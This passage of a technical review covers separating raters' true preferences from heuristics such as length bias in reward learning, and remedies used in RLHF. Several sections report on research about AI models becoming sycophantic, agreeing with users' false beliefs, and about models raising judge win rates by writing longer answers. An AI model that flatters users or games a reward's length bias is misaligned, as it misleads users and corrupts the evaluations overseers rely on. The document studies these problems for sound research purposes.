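| Prior standard deviation of w | Prior standard deviation of b | Final estimate of w | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (no heuristic) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
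| 0.5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

A learner that rules out the heuristic in advance becomes certain that the rater values length. Learners that allow for the heuristic stay uncertain no matter how many choices they see, which accurately reflects their evidence.

The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two scientific theories make identical predictions, no data can change their relative probability, but either works equally well for prediction. The choice does matter for rewards, because an AI system that maximises a reward with w = 0.5 will pad its answers, and one with w = −0.5 will cut them short.

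### What the switch model can separate

A rater who sometimes switches to the heuristic is easier to diagnose, because the choices made with it don't depend on how much better one answer is. Suppose one rater values only accuracy, with a weight of 2, but 30% of the time picks the longer answer regardless of accuracy. Another rater uses no heuristic and has weights of 1.44 on accuracy and 0.96 on length. If the answers differ by one unit in each feature, both raters pick the more accurate answer 92% of the time when it is longer and 62% when it is shorter.

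Pairs with a bigger difference in accuracy distinguish the two raters. If the shorter answer is three units more accurate, the rater with the heuristic picks it 70% of the time and the other rater 97%.

This assumes that the heuristic rate stays constant as the accuracy gap grows, which is false for raters who fall back on length only when undecided. It also assumes that the reward keeps growing with accuracy. If the value of extra accuracy levels off, a rater with no heuristic could also stop at 70%.

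The learner must also know which of the two rules is the heuristic. In the running example with 200 choices, the data favoured hypothesis A (accuracy determines the reward) over hypothesis B (length outweighs accuracy) by 8.8 million to 1. But that learner considered only one shortcut, picking the longer answer. Suppose the learner also allows for a shortcut under B, picking the more accurate answer. A rater who values accuracy but goes by length 75% of the time makes the same choices as one who values length but goes by accuracy 25% of the time. With flat priors on both heuristic rates, the odds fall to exactly 1 to 1.

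Hardly anyone would believe that a rater values length and uses accuracy as a shortcut. This doubt is reasonable, but it comes from what we know about people, not from the 200 choices.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) extend the problem to all behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure, including any biases, that turns the reward into behaviour. For pairwise choices, the likelihood serves as the planner. Their learner is given what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help it.

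Any reward fits the behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, such as one that ignores the reward and outputs whatever the person does. A Bayesian learner therefore needs a prior over planners to learn anything about the reward.

An obvious candidate is Occam's razor, which favours simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The trouble is that some absurd explanations are very short:

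- The person values nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person values doing exactly what they do, and does it perfectly.
- The person hates doing what they do, and always picks the worst option.

A program that generates the person's behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of these absurd explanations. Every correct explanation also generates that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that does. The absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as a correct explanation can be.

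Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward from its opposite. If a planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that flips the sign of its reward before applying p. Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which opposite rewards lead to the same action. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and expect to win, based on the cards. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and expect him to win because he seems confident.

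The last premise is that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to specify each bias in detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate or for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order in which questions are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner guided by simplicity would prefer an absurd explanation, so it needs what they call normative assumptions, such as beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

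They offer this last premise as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is complicated, so the reasonable explanation may be complicated and still be the shortest program that produces the behaviour. The extra information it contains need not make it longer either. For example, the shortest program that generates a record of events may include the laws of physics, even though those laws also imply what would have happened in other circumstances and the record does not.

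The problem of opposite rewards does not depend on this conjecture. Flipping two signs may add a few bits to a program, and a simplicity prior typically halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. But which version is shorter can depend on the programming language, so program length is a poor basis for deciding whether someone likes or hates what they choose.

### Why bias is harder than noise

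If people were rational apart from random noise, a simplicity prior might do better, since random noise has a short description. Armstrong uses anchoring to show why bias is different from noise. In a classic experiment, experimenters asked people about the last two digits of their social security number, and those digits then affected how much they offered for a product.

In a simplified version, someone thinks a keyboard is worth $25, and their stated price varies randomly around that with a standard deviation of $5. After they have thought about a number s, their average price becomes

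¾ × $25 + ¼ × s

Someone whose number is 85 offers $40 on average. There are three explanations:

- The keyboard is worth $25 to them, and the rest is noise.
- The keyboard is worth $25 to them, and anchoring shifts the price they state.
- They really value the keyboard more when they have a high number in mind, and state that value with some noise.

The data soon rule out pure noise as an explanation. If the numbers are spread evenly from 0 to 99, each answer lowers its odds against the other two explanations about sixfold on average, so ten answers lower them by a factor of tens of millions. But the other two predict exactly the same prices. They are also about equally complex, because both contain the same formula, one in the planner and the other in the reward.

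A learner could penalise complexity in the planner more than in the reward, or the reverse. Either rule will sometimes be wrong, because people have both complicated biases and complicated tastes, for instance in food and music.

### What modest assumptions can recover

Armstrong and Mindermann do not think the problem is hopeless. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond simplicity. If a few of these assumptions are enough, a learner might infer the rest from data.

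Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, used simulated demonstrations to test whether choices alone can separate the reward from the heuristic. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This assumption is not enough by itself, because consistently minimising the opposite reward produces the same choices as maximising the reward. They therefore also assumed either that the learner knows the person's reward in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

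The simulated people moved around grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, discounted the future hyperbolically, or were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. A neural network learned to imitate their planning from 8,000 demonstrations. In the version with known rewards, the team gave the learner the rewards for 7,000 of these, and it inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. The team measured what share of the maximum reward an optimal planner would collect if it planned using the inferred reward.

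| How the learner modelled the person | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal | 67% |
| Assumed optimal apart from random errors | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86% |
| Learned, with no such starting point | 3% |

Without known rewards or an optimal starting point, the method learned almost nothing useful from the same number of demonstrations. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that data cannot replace assumptions about the planner. With either known rewards or an optimal starting point, learning the bias worked better on average than treating it as noise.

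But the neural network was an imperfect planner. When the simulated people planned perfectly, it recovered about 87% of the reward, while a learner with an exact planning algorithm recovered 98%. The exact learner also did better on people who fell for nearby temptations, 96% against 91%, though it did not model their bias. It averaged only 72% across all the simulated people, so it must have done much worse on some of the others. Shah and colleagues conclude that learners need a middle ground between learning biases from scratch and using what is already known about them.

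### Reward, attention and defaults

The same difficulty arises for pairwise choices, as Xing proved in July 2026. In the limited-attention model described earlier, the log-odds of a choice are the default plus the attention multiplier times the reward gap. Very different raters can therefore choose option 1 over option 2 equally often:

| Reward gap | Attention multiplier | Default | Log-odds | Option 1 chosen |
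|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| −2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 73% |

For the last rater, option 2 is better. Xing's proof covers a whole dataset at once. For any rewards and any attention multipliers, we can set each pair's default to the part of its log-odds that they leave unexplained, and the model then reproduces every choice probability exactly. If we rule out defaults, the rewards must agree with the majority choice on each pair, but the choices still don't determine the sizes of the reward gaps.

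Repeating a comparison does not help separate the reward from the heuristic, because each pair provides only one number, its log-odds, and repetition only measures that number more precisely. The proof lets every pair have its own default and multiplier. If a few features determined them instead, the model would have fewer unknowns and might be identifiable. The push on length would still not be identifiable, even if it were the same for every pair.

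Comparisons can also leave the rater's uncertainty undetermined. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer an average reward and a standard deviation, and proves that multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same factor leaves every choice probability unchanged. To fix this, the method also uses the probability that an answer clears each of two absolute standards. If the standards are at 0 and 1, and an answer clears them 84% and 50% of the time, its average and standard deviation must both be 1. Adding these standards would not remove a length bias if raters also judge long answers too generously against them.

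### Identifying a bias by intervention

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an observer can do more by changing what the person experiences. They study a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and learns from the results. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

Suppose an option succeeds 40% of the time and the user mistakes half of its failures for successes. The user sees a success rate of 70%, and so behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 70% of the time. The team proves that no number of observed choices can distinguish the two users when the bias is fixed in this way. In their simulations, classifiers that saw up to 800 choices per user did no better than chance.

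Confirmation bias leads users to dismiss bad results that contradict what they already believe. The observer can tell biased users from unbiased ones by making an option fail repeatedly, since an unbiased user gives up on it and a biased one keeps choosing it. In one simulation, an ideal classifier could tell the two apart about 95% of the time after 16 forced failures in a row. A gentler version, which intervened only when users picked the option themselves, took 27 rounds. The simulated bias was extreme, hiding at least 99% of failures, but the test also worked for some weaker biases.

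The test can fail for a fixed bias. If users overlook some successes but never misread a failure, forced failures look the same to biased and unbiased users. Biechy and colleagues also warn that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and they say that fabricating results should not be allowed.

For pairwise choices, a more honest intervention is to show the rater repeatedly that the longer answer contained errors. A rater who used length as a guide to accuracy should then stop favouring longer answers. A rater who values length should continue, but so may one who picks longer answers out of habit.

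### Comparisons with known answers

The most direct way to separate w from b is to collect choices for which we already know one of them. Suppose we estimate from 10,000 ordinary choices that w + b = 0.5, with a standard error of 0.02. We then take 400 answers and make a padded copy of each that is one unit longer but adds no information. If padding has no value, the reward gap is zero and the log-odds of choosing the padded copy equal b.

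Suppose the rater picks the padded copy in 240 of the 400 pairs. Then

b ≈ ln(240/160) ≈ 0.41

w ≈ 0.50 − 0.41 = 0.09

The 95% interval for w is about 0.09 ± 0.20. It excludes 0.5, so the rater values length less than the ordinary choices suggested, but it includes zero. With 4,000 padded pairs and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 0.09 ± 0.07.

The extra pairs help because the team added an assumption that the choices do not contain, which is that padding is worthless. If the rater enjoys long answers for their own sake, this assumption is wrong and the calculation treats a value as a bias. Length must also sway the rater as strongly in padded copies as in ordinary answers. Raters who notice the padding may stop relying on length, which would make the estimate of b too small and the estimate of w too large.

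Separate ratings can serve the same purpose. In *How prior preferences determine decision-making frames and biases in the human brain*, Lopez-Persem, Domenech and Pessiglione (2016) asked 24 people to rate foods, music and magazines one at a time, and then to choose between items from two categories, such as jazz and rock. When two items had the same rating, people picked the one from the category they generally preferred about 66% of the time. A second group of 23 people showed almost the same bias.

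This looks like a bias that adds about 0.65 in log-odds to the effect of the items' value, but errors in the ratings could also produce it. If a jazz fan gives a jazz album and a rock album the same rating, and ratings contain some error, they probably like the jazz album more. The choices and ratings alone do not rule this out, which is one reason the researchers also looked at response times.

### Randomising position and length

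Position is an easy case because we can safely assume that raters do not value an answer for being on the left. We can measure the effect of position by showing the same pair in both orders. If a rater picks answer A 80% of the time when it is on the left and 60% when it is on the right, the log-odds of picking A are 1.39 and 0.41. Their average, 0.90, is A's reward advantage, and half their difference, 0.49, is the bias towards the left.

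In ordinary data, longer answers may also be more accurate or more detailed, so a learner can mistake the value of detail for the effect of length. Lengthening answers at random breaks this link and lets a team measure the effect of length itself. But that effect is still w + b, and separating w from b takes a further assumption, such as that padding is worthless.

In *Decomposing categorical and item-specific preferences using sequential sampling models*, people rated snacks, then chose between them, with one side of the screen randomly designated as the target. The researchers gave people different reasons to favour the target side. For some it usually had the better snack, for others it came with a 25-cent bonus, and for others it had twice as much food. Any of these could make people choose the target side more often. Using response times as well as choices, the researchers found a general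 readiness to pick the target side when it usually had the better snack, a bias tied to the options themselves when it came with the bonus, and a bias that depended on quantity when it had double portions.

### The same pair under different conditions

Some conditions, such as time pressure, change the strength of a heuristic more than they change the reward. Suppose hurried raters favor the longer of two equally accurate answers with log-odds of 0.5 per unit of extra length, and the same raters have log-odds of 0.2 when given plenty of time. If extra time can weaken the heuristic's push toward longer answers but not reverse it, and does not make raters care less about length, then w, the reward's weight on length, is at most 0.2, and the heuristic accounted for at least 0.3 of the original 0.5. The 0.2 is only an upper limit on w because some of the heuristic's effect may survive careful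 reading.

*Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay* supports the idea that haste strengthens a predisposition. When people chose between selfish and generous options, time pressure strengthened their usual tendency and a forced delay weakened it. Without a predisposition, time pressure should have weakened that tendency.

A dataset that pools judgments from different conditions loses this information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that if judgments depend on the rater's state, such as stress, a reward model trained on all of them fits the average over those states. Recording the conditions would let a team compare them, but the team would still have to decide which condition brings out the rater's real values. Seeing how Alice, the poker player, plays when she knows Bob's cards would help, because it would remove the doubt about what she expects.

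### Response times and gaze

Response times are a second measurement of each choice. Researchers usually interpret them with the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for the two options builds up noisily until it reaches a boundary and the person chooses. The difference in reward between the options sets the drift, which is the average speed and direction of the buildup. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that the model reduces to Bradley–Terry if we ignore the times.

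A predisposition can enter this model as a head start. *A computational account of how individuals resolve the dilemma of dirty money* describes the starting point as a leaning that exists before the person sees the details of the options, and the drift as reflecting how they evaluate those details. In the length example, suppose one rater values length and has a drift of 0.5 towards the longer answer, while another is indifferent to length but starts closer to the boundary for that answer. With a suitable head start, both pick the longer answer 62% of the time. The first rater takes equally long on average whichever answer they choose, but the second takes 40% longer when they choose the shorter one, because they start further from its boundary.

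Lopez-Persem and colleagues found that people chose items from their preferred category about 0.36 seconds faster than the alternatives, and that the bias was strongest in their fastest choices. A model with a shifted starting point explained the data better than one with a shifted drift. This counts against the idea that the ratings had merely understated how much people liked those items, since a hidden difference in value should have shown up in the drift.

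Xing tested how much response times reveal about the size of the reward gap, using existing data on 31,854 choices by 25 participants. Participants saw two tilted bars and picked the one closer to a target angle, so the experimenters knew the true gap on every trial. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about how much better it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much better it was. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

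That is still very little information per choice, so a learner would have to combine many response times. A given gap also changed the log-odds six times as much for the most sensitive participant as for the least, which is a reason to model raters separately. Judging answers also differs from judging angles. A rater who overlooks a serious error in an answer may take as long as they would on a true tie, because the response time reflects the difference they noticed.

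The participants' gaze also predicted their choices. With the true gap held fixed, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, about as much as one extra level of quality. Gaze could therefore help a learner estimate the default in Xing's model. But people may look longer at an option because they are already leaning towards it, so attention did not necessarily cause the increase.

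Other work uses response times to estimate rewards more generally. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that some learners cannot adapt to every new kind of rater from choices alone, but can if they also see response times. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) allows for a head start towards one answer that varies from choice to choice, provided it averages zero. A constant head start towards longer answers would violate that condition.

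Even a perfect estimate of the starting point would not be enough to determine what the rater values, because a heuristic can also act while the rater is reading. If every extra paragraph makes an answer seem better, for instance, the heuristic changes the drift, just as a value does. *Mouse-Tracking Substantiates the Contributions of Predispositions and Evaluations in Value-Based Choice* raises a more basic concern, that starting points and drifts are model parameters that we cannot observe directly, and uses mouse movements as a further check on them.

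### Restricting the heuristic to a known family

A learner can also use what psychologists know about a heuristic to limit the forms it can take. This separates w from b if the heuristic and the reward respond differently to the same feature. Suppose earlier research has shown that the push towards longer answers grows up to a difference of 100 words and then stays constant, while the value of length keeps growing in proportion. With length measured in hundreds of words, the log-odds for two equally accurate answers are

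- w + b for a difference of 100 words
- 3w + b for a difference of 300 words

If the choices show log-odds of 0.5 and 0.7, then w = 0.1 and b = 0.4. If value explained the whole effect, the log-odds at 300 words would be 1.5, so the rater would pick the longer answer 82% of the time instead of 67%.

Here the different shapes of the two curves separate w from b, as the padded copies did before. If the value of length to readers also levels off, and at the same point as the heuristic's push, the two equations become identical and the choices again determine only w + b.

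## Handling biased preferences when training language models

To train a language model on human choices, developers first fit a reward model, a network that scores answers. They usually do this by maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood of raters' choices between answers. They then train the language model to write higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

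A bias in the choices can grow as it passes through both stages. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which the longer answer wins 56–63% of the time in open datasets of such choices. Reward models trained on these datasets turn that mild imbalance into a strong link between length and score.

### How a push in the choices reaches the final model

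In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia trace this path for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. They consider prompts that convey a false belief, such as one in which a user asks whether muscle turns into fat and guesses that it does. Each answer either agrees with the belief or corrects it.

Suppose the reward model is finished and gives answer y the score r(y). If the starting model writes y with probability π₀(y), the ideal result of the second stage is a model that writes it with probability

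π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(t × r(y))

where t is the strength of the optimisation. A weaker penalty for leaving the starting point means a higher t.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correcting one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap means raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. With t = 4, the odds of agreeing grow by a factor of exp(2) ≈ 7.4, so the final model agrees 65% of the time. With t = 10, it agrees 97% of the time.

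When scores vary within each group, agreement increases exactly when the average of exp(t × r) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones, where r is an answer's score and t is the strength of optimisation. When optimisation is weak, it is enough to compare the average scores. Strong optimisation gives more weight to rare, very high scores, which can change whether agreement rises or falls. For example, if all agreeing answers score 1, while one correcting answer in ten scores 5 and the rest score 0, then agreement rises at t = 0.2 but falls at t = 1.

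The scores come from the raters' choices, so the next step is to find which choices favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues pair each agreeing answer with each correcting one and average the log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer, weighting answers by how often the starting model writes them. If the choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, this average equals the difference between the two groups' average scores.

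Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average than correcting answers. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat any correcting answer 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are −0.09, so their average score is slightly lower.

If the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified, agreeing answers can score lower on average even when the average log-odds favour them. The paper proves this with an example of four answers, two agreeing (a and b) and two correcting (c and d). Raters choose b over d 98% of the time, d over c 94% and c over b 64%, a cycle that no reward function can reproduce. The average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores are on average 0.07 lower for the agreeing answers than for the correcting ones.

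The condition still works if the tilt is large compared with the misfit. Suppose the real and fitted probabilities for these pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ and differ by e on average. Then agreeing answers score higher on average whenever the average log-odds exceed e/(δ(1 − δ)). If the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, this threshold is 0.22, about the log-odds of a 55% preference.

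To see how often public reward models favour agreement, the team had language models write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts. Style may explain part of this gap, because the instructions that produced agreement also encouraged a more supportive tone.

The gap did predict the effect of optimisation. The team sampled several answers from another language model and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others.

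Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction, which subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They calculate the penalty that keeps agreement at its starting level while changing the final model as little as possible. They did not test the correction, and it requires a reliable way to detect such agreement during training.

### Random errors and reliance on length

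Sycophancy starts from a consistent bias in raters' choices. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that random errors may also leave a reward model with a consistent bias. Wu took 160,800 comparisons of chatbot answers and randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu then trained reward models and measured the average gap between their scores for the chosen and rejected answers in a clean test set.

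In fitted curves, this gap halves at a swap rate of 16% for a model with 86 million parameters and 33% for one with 2 billion. By the flip formula given earlier, if a reward model matched the choice probabilities exactly, the gap would halve at a swap rate of 25% on pairs where raters split almost evenly and 15% on pairs where they choose one answer 95% of the time.

Accuracy on test pairs, the usual quality check, barely reflects the damage from swapped labels. Swapping 10% of labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps did much more harm than swapping those on the 30% with the largest, changing the smaller model's preferred answer on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23%.

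Swapping labels also increased reliance on length. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with clean labels, 0.22 with 10% or 20% of labels swapped, and 0.29 with 30%. If swaps weakened every influence on the score by the same proportion, the correlation would stay about the same. Length may keep more of its influence because a network can learn it more easily than accuracy, though Wu's experiment does not establish the cause.

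When 50% of labels are swapped, the ordinary correlation with length is 0.15, no higher than the 0.16 with clean labels. Wu instead contrasts the 0.16 with 0.39, which is the rank correlation at 50% swaps. Labels swapped half the time carry no information, so any remaining link with length must come from the network or the training procedure.

The increase up to 30% still means a developer cannot assume random errors will average out in the trained model. Wu did not test whether the robust losses described earlier for flipped labels would prevent the increase.

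In a separate experiment, 50 people compared AI answers and then explained some of their choices. In 200 cases the page secretly showed them the answer they had rejected, and they noticed only 9% of the time. This suggests that asking raters for reasons is a weak check, since many readily defended an answer they had not picked. It doesn't show how many recorded choices are wrong, because the swap came after the choice.

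### Raters' temporary states

The same rater may also judge differently when distressed or exhausted. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how such a change could affect the final model. If a share f of choices comes from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ.

For example, if 20% of choices come from strained raters whose preference for comforting answers is 15 percentage points stronger, the overall preference rises by 3 points. On a pair that would otherwise be even, this adds 0.12 to the reward gap, which multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by about 3.3 at an optimisation strength of t = 10.

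Shared working conditions make such a shift harder to measure. If raters work in groups of 200 and their judgments have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation does not change the size of the average shift.

These numbers are all illustrative because the paper has no data of its own. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation. The hypothesis is that strained raters favour answers that validate the user's feelings immediately and suggest practical help only later.

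The proposed audit would test language models' answers for that pattern. It uses 200 prompts, split equally between trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. For each answer, it measures features such as how early the first validating sentence comes and the ratio of validating sentences to practical suggestions. A planned pilot would compare three successive training stages of the open model Tulu 3.

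The pattern should be strongest on distressing prompts and weak on neutral ones. But a developer's deliberate choice or other training data could produce the same result, so the audit alone cannot show that the raters caused it. Showing this would require records of individual raters' choices and working conditions, or a controlled experiment.

### Lowering β for suspect choices

If a developer can identify which choices are likely to be biased, the simplest remedy is to give them less influence. Horter and colleagues do this in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* by giving each choice its own rationality parameter:

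β = σ(k × (θ − D))

A language model judge estimates D, the probability that a choice reflects a cognitive bias. β falls as D rises, reaching one half at the threshold D = θ, and k sets how steeply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.1 gets β = 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets β = 0.02.

The judge assesses the chosen answer as well as the question. A rater who avoids the bias on a tricky question therefore keeps a high β, and the reward model can still learn from that choice.

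Giving choices different values of β can overturn a majority. Suppose raters compare the same two answers four times and choose the biased one three times. With β = 1 for every choice, the best-fitting reward for the correct answer is 1.1 lower than for the biased one. Lowering β equally for all four choices widens this gap. With β = 0.02 for the three biased choices and 0.98 for the correct one, the correct answer's reward is about 3.6 higher. For this three-to-one split, the correct answer gets the higher reward if the β for the correct choice is more than three times the β for each biased choice.

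Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. One has 205 questions and the other, CogBias, has about 29,000. For each question, they paired the correct answer with one that the bias would favour. They used simulated raters rather than people, marking the biased answer as preferred a preset share of the time.

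They then trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train a language model. On CogBias, the language model chose the correct answer this often:

| Biased choices for each correct one | Same β for every choice | β lowered for suspect choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

Before this training, the language model was right 42% of the time. On the smaller dataset, with three biased choices for each correct one, the method reached 49%, compared with about 10% for a fixed β. But that test had only 21 questions, and the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

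The results depend heavily on how well the judge recognises each bias. On CogBias, accuracy improved by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β model for all 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time. For the four types it recognised less than 55% of the time, accuracy improved by at most one point. The results also relied on labelled data, since the team used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where it was consistently wrong, and chose k and θ using questions with known answers.

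In the 20-pair example, a judge might flag all six choices of the longer, less accurate answer. If the learner then ignored those six, the other 14 would all fit hypothesis A (accuracy determines the reward), but two would contradict B (length outweighs accuracy). At a 5% flip rate, that favours A by 361 to 1. Including the heuristic in the likelihood favoured A by only 2.4 to 1 on the same 20 choices.

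The learner's extra confidence in A comes from the judge. If the rater really valued length, the judge would still flag the same six choices, and the learner's confidence in A would rise just as much. The risk of mistaking a real preference for a bias is small in CogBias, where the correct answers are known, but much larger for questions of taste.

Ignoring a biased choice also wastes information. In an earlier example, a rater had a known bias of 3 towards the longer answer, and the shorter answer's advantage in accuracy was worth either 1 or 5. If the rater chooses the longer answer, that favours 1 over 5 by about 7 to 1, but a learner that sets β close to zero learns almost nothing from the choice.

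### Removing the effect of length from the score

Another approach keeps all the choices, estimates how much length affected them, and removes that effect. Developers have used it mainly to rank language models. AlpacaEval, for example, has a version of GPT-4 compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. This judge tends to favour longer answers, so a model can rank higher by writing more.

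To correct for this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic model in which the log-odds of winning are the sum of three terms:

- the overall difference in quality between the two models
- an effect of the difference in length, which levels off when the difference is large
- an effect of the instruction's difficulty, which can differ between the models

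They then set the length term to zero and recalculate the model's win rate. If the quality and difficulty terms add up to 0.2 and the length term is 0.6, the win rate is 69% before the correction and 55% after it.

When one GPT-4 model was told to be concise or detailed, its AlpacaEval win rate ranged from 23% to 64% before the correction for length and from 42% to 52% after it. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and a ranking from human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, based on 38 models (p = 0.07). Human votes also have a length bias, so closer agreement with them does not show that the correction isolated quality.

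Models can still raise their corrected win rate somewhat by changing the length of their responses. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), asking a model for different lengths moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%. The paper also argues that many requests have no well-defined right length.

In August 2024, the voting site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, introduced the style adjustment described earlier, which rates each model by its estimated strength, excluding the contribution of the style terms. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that, of these terms, length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

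The method has since spread. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) extended it to emojis and emotional tone, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also corrects for loading time. Adjusted ratings are the default on Arena's site, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* records updates to the site as recently as October 2026.

Such a correction removes the whole effect of length, w + b in the earlier notation, including any value raters place on it. It can also remove some of the value of accuracy or detail if better answers tend to be longer. The Arena team acknowledges this problem, citing step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

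The correction is harder to apply to a reward model than to a leaderboard. A leaderboard gives each language model a single quality score, which cannot change with the length of a particular answer. A reward model takes the whole answer as input, so its score can still depend on length even if the likelihood has a separate length term. Developers therefore need a further constraint. Wang and colleagues mention designs that give the reward model a separate output for length, and length penalties applied while training the language model.

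### Reweighting the training data

Wang and colleagues instead change how much each comparison counts during training, using a benchmark to decide which should count more or less. They first trained a reward model on about 75,000 comparisons and measured its bias with RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is correct. In Easy pairs the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted, in Hard pairs the incorrect answer is, and in Normal pairs both answers have the same style. The reward model was right on 88% of the Easy pairs but only 42% of the Hard ones.

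The next step was to estimate how each training comparison contributes to that gap. The team sampled many slightly altered versions of the reward model. If versions that fit a particular comparison better also tend to do better on the Hard pairs, giving that comparison more weight should improve performance on the Hard pairs. The *susceptibility* expresses this as a number:

susceptibility = −covariance(loss on the benchmark pairs, loss on the comparison − average training loss)

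Both losses are log losses, as before. A negative susceptibility means that extra weight on the comparison should lower the benchmark loss.

The team then chose a target, which was to raise the loss on the Easy pairs and lower it on the Normal and Hard ones. They calculated the smallest set of weight changes that should produce it, assuming that the effects are proportional to the changes and add up. The weight of comparison j is

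1 + α × sⱼ

where sⱼ is the calculated change and α sets the overall strength. About 5% of the weights came out negative. For those comparisons, the team swapped the chosen and rejected answers and used the size of the weight. Finally, they retrained the reward model from the beginning.

| | Original accuracy | After reweighting | With separate targets for each topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
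| RM-Bench, Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

Reweighting raised accuracy on the Hard pairs by 14 percentage points and lowered it on the Easy ones by the same amount. The reward model therefore relied less on style without becoming more accurate overall. In ordinary chat, its accuracy became about 66% on both Easy and Hard pairs, while on code it hardly changed.

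As a side effect, reweighting cut accuracy on Easy pairs from 96% to 52% for safety questions that a model should answer rather than refuse. The team traced much of this drop to 2,112 training comparisons in which a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal. Reweighting had treated these as examples of length bias and reduced their average weight to 0.27. When the team reset the weights to 1, the drop shrank from 44 points to 13, and the improvement on the Hard pairs remained.

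Setting separate targets for each of five topics nearly removed this side effect, but it also swapped 18% of the training labels, and accuracy on the other benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 4.3 points.

The team used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure the result, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the settings, so neither is a fully independent test. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The same weights raised accuracy on the Hard pairs by 16 points for a smaller model in the same family and 14 points for a larger one, but by only 3 points for a model from another family.

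### What each remedy assumes and discards

All three remedies need a judgement about which influences on a choice are legitimate, and they get it from different places.

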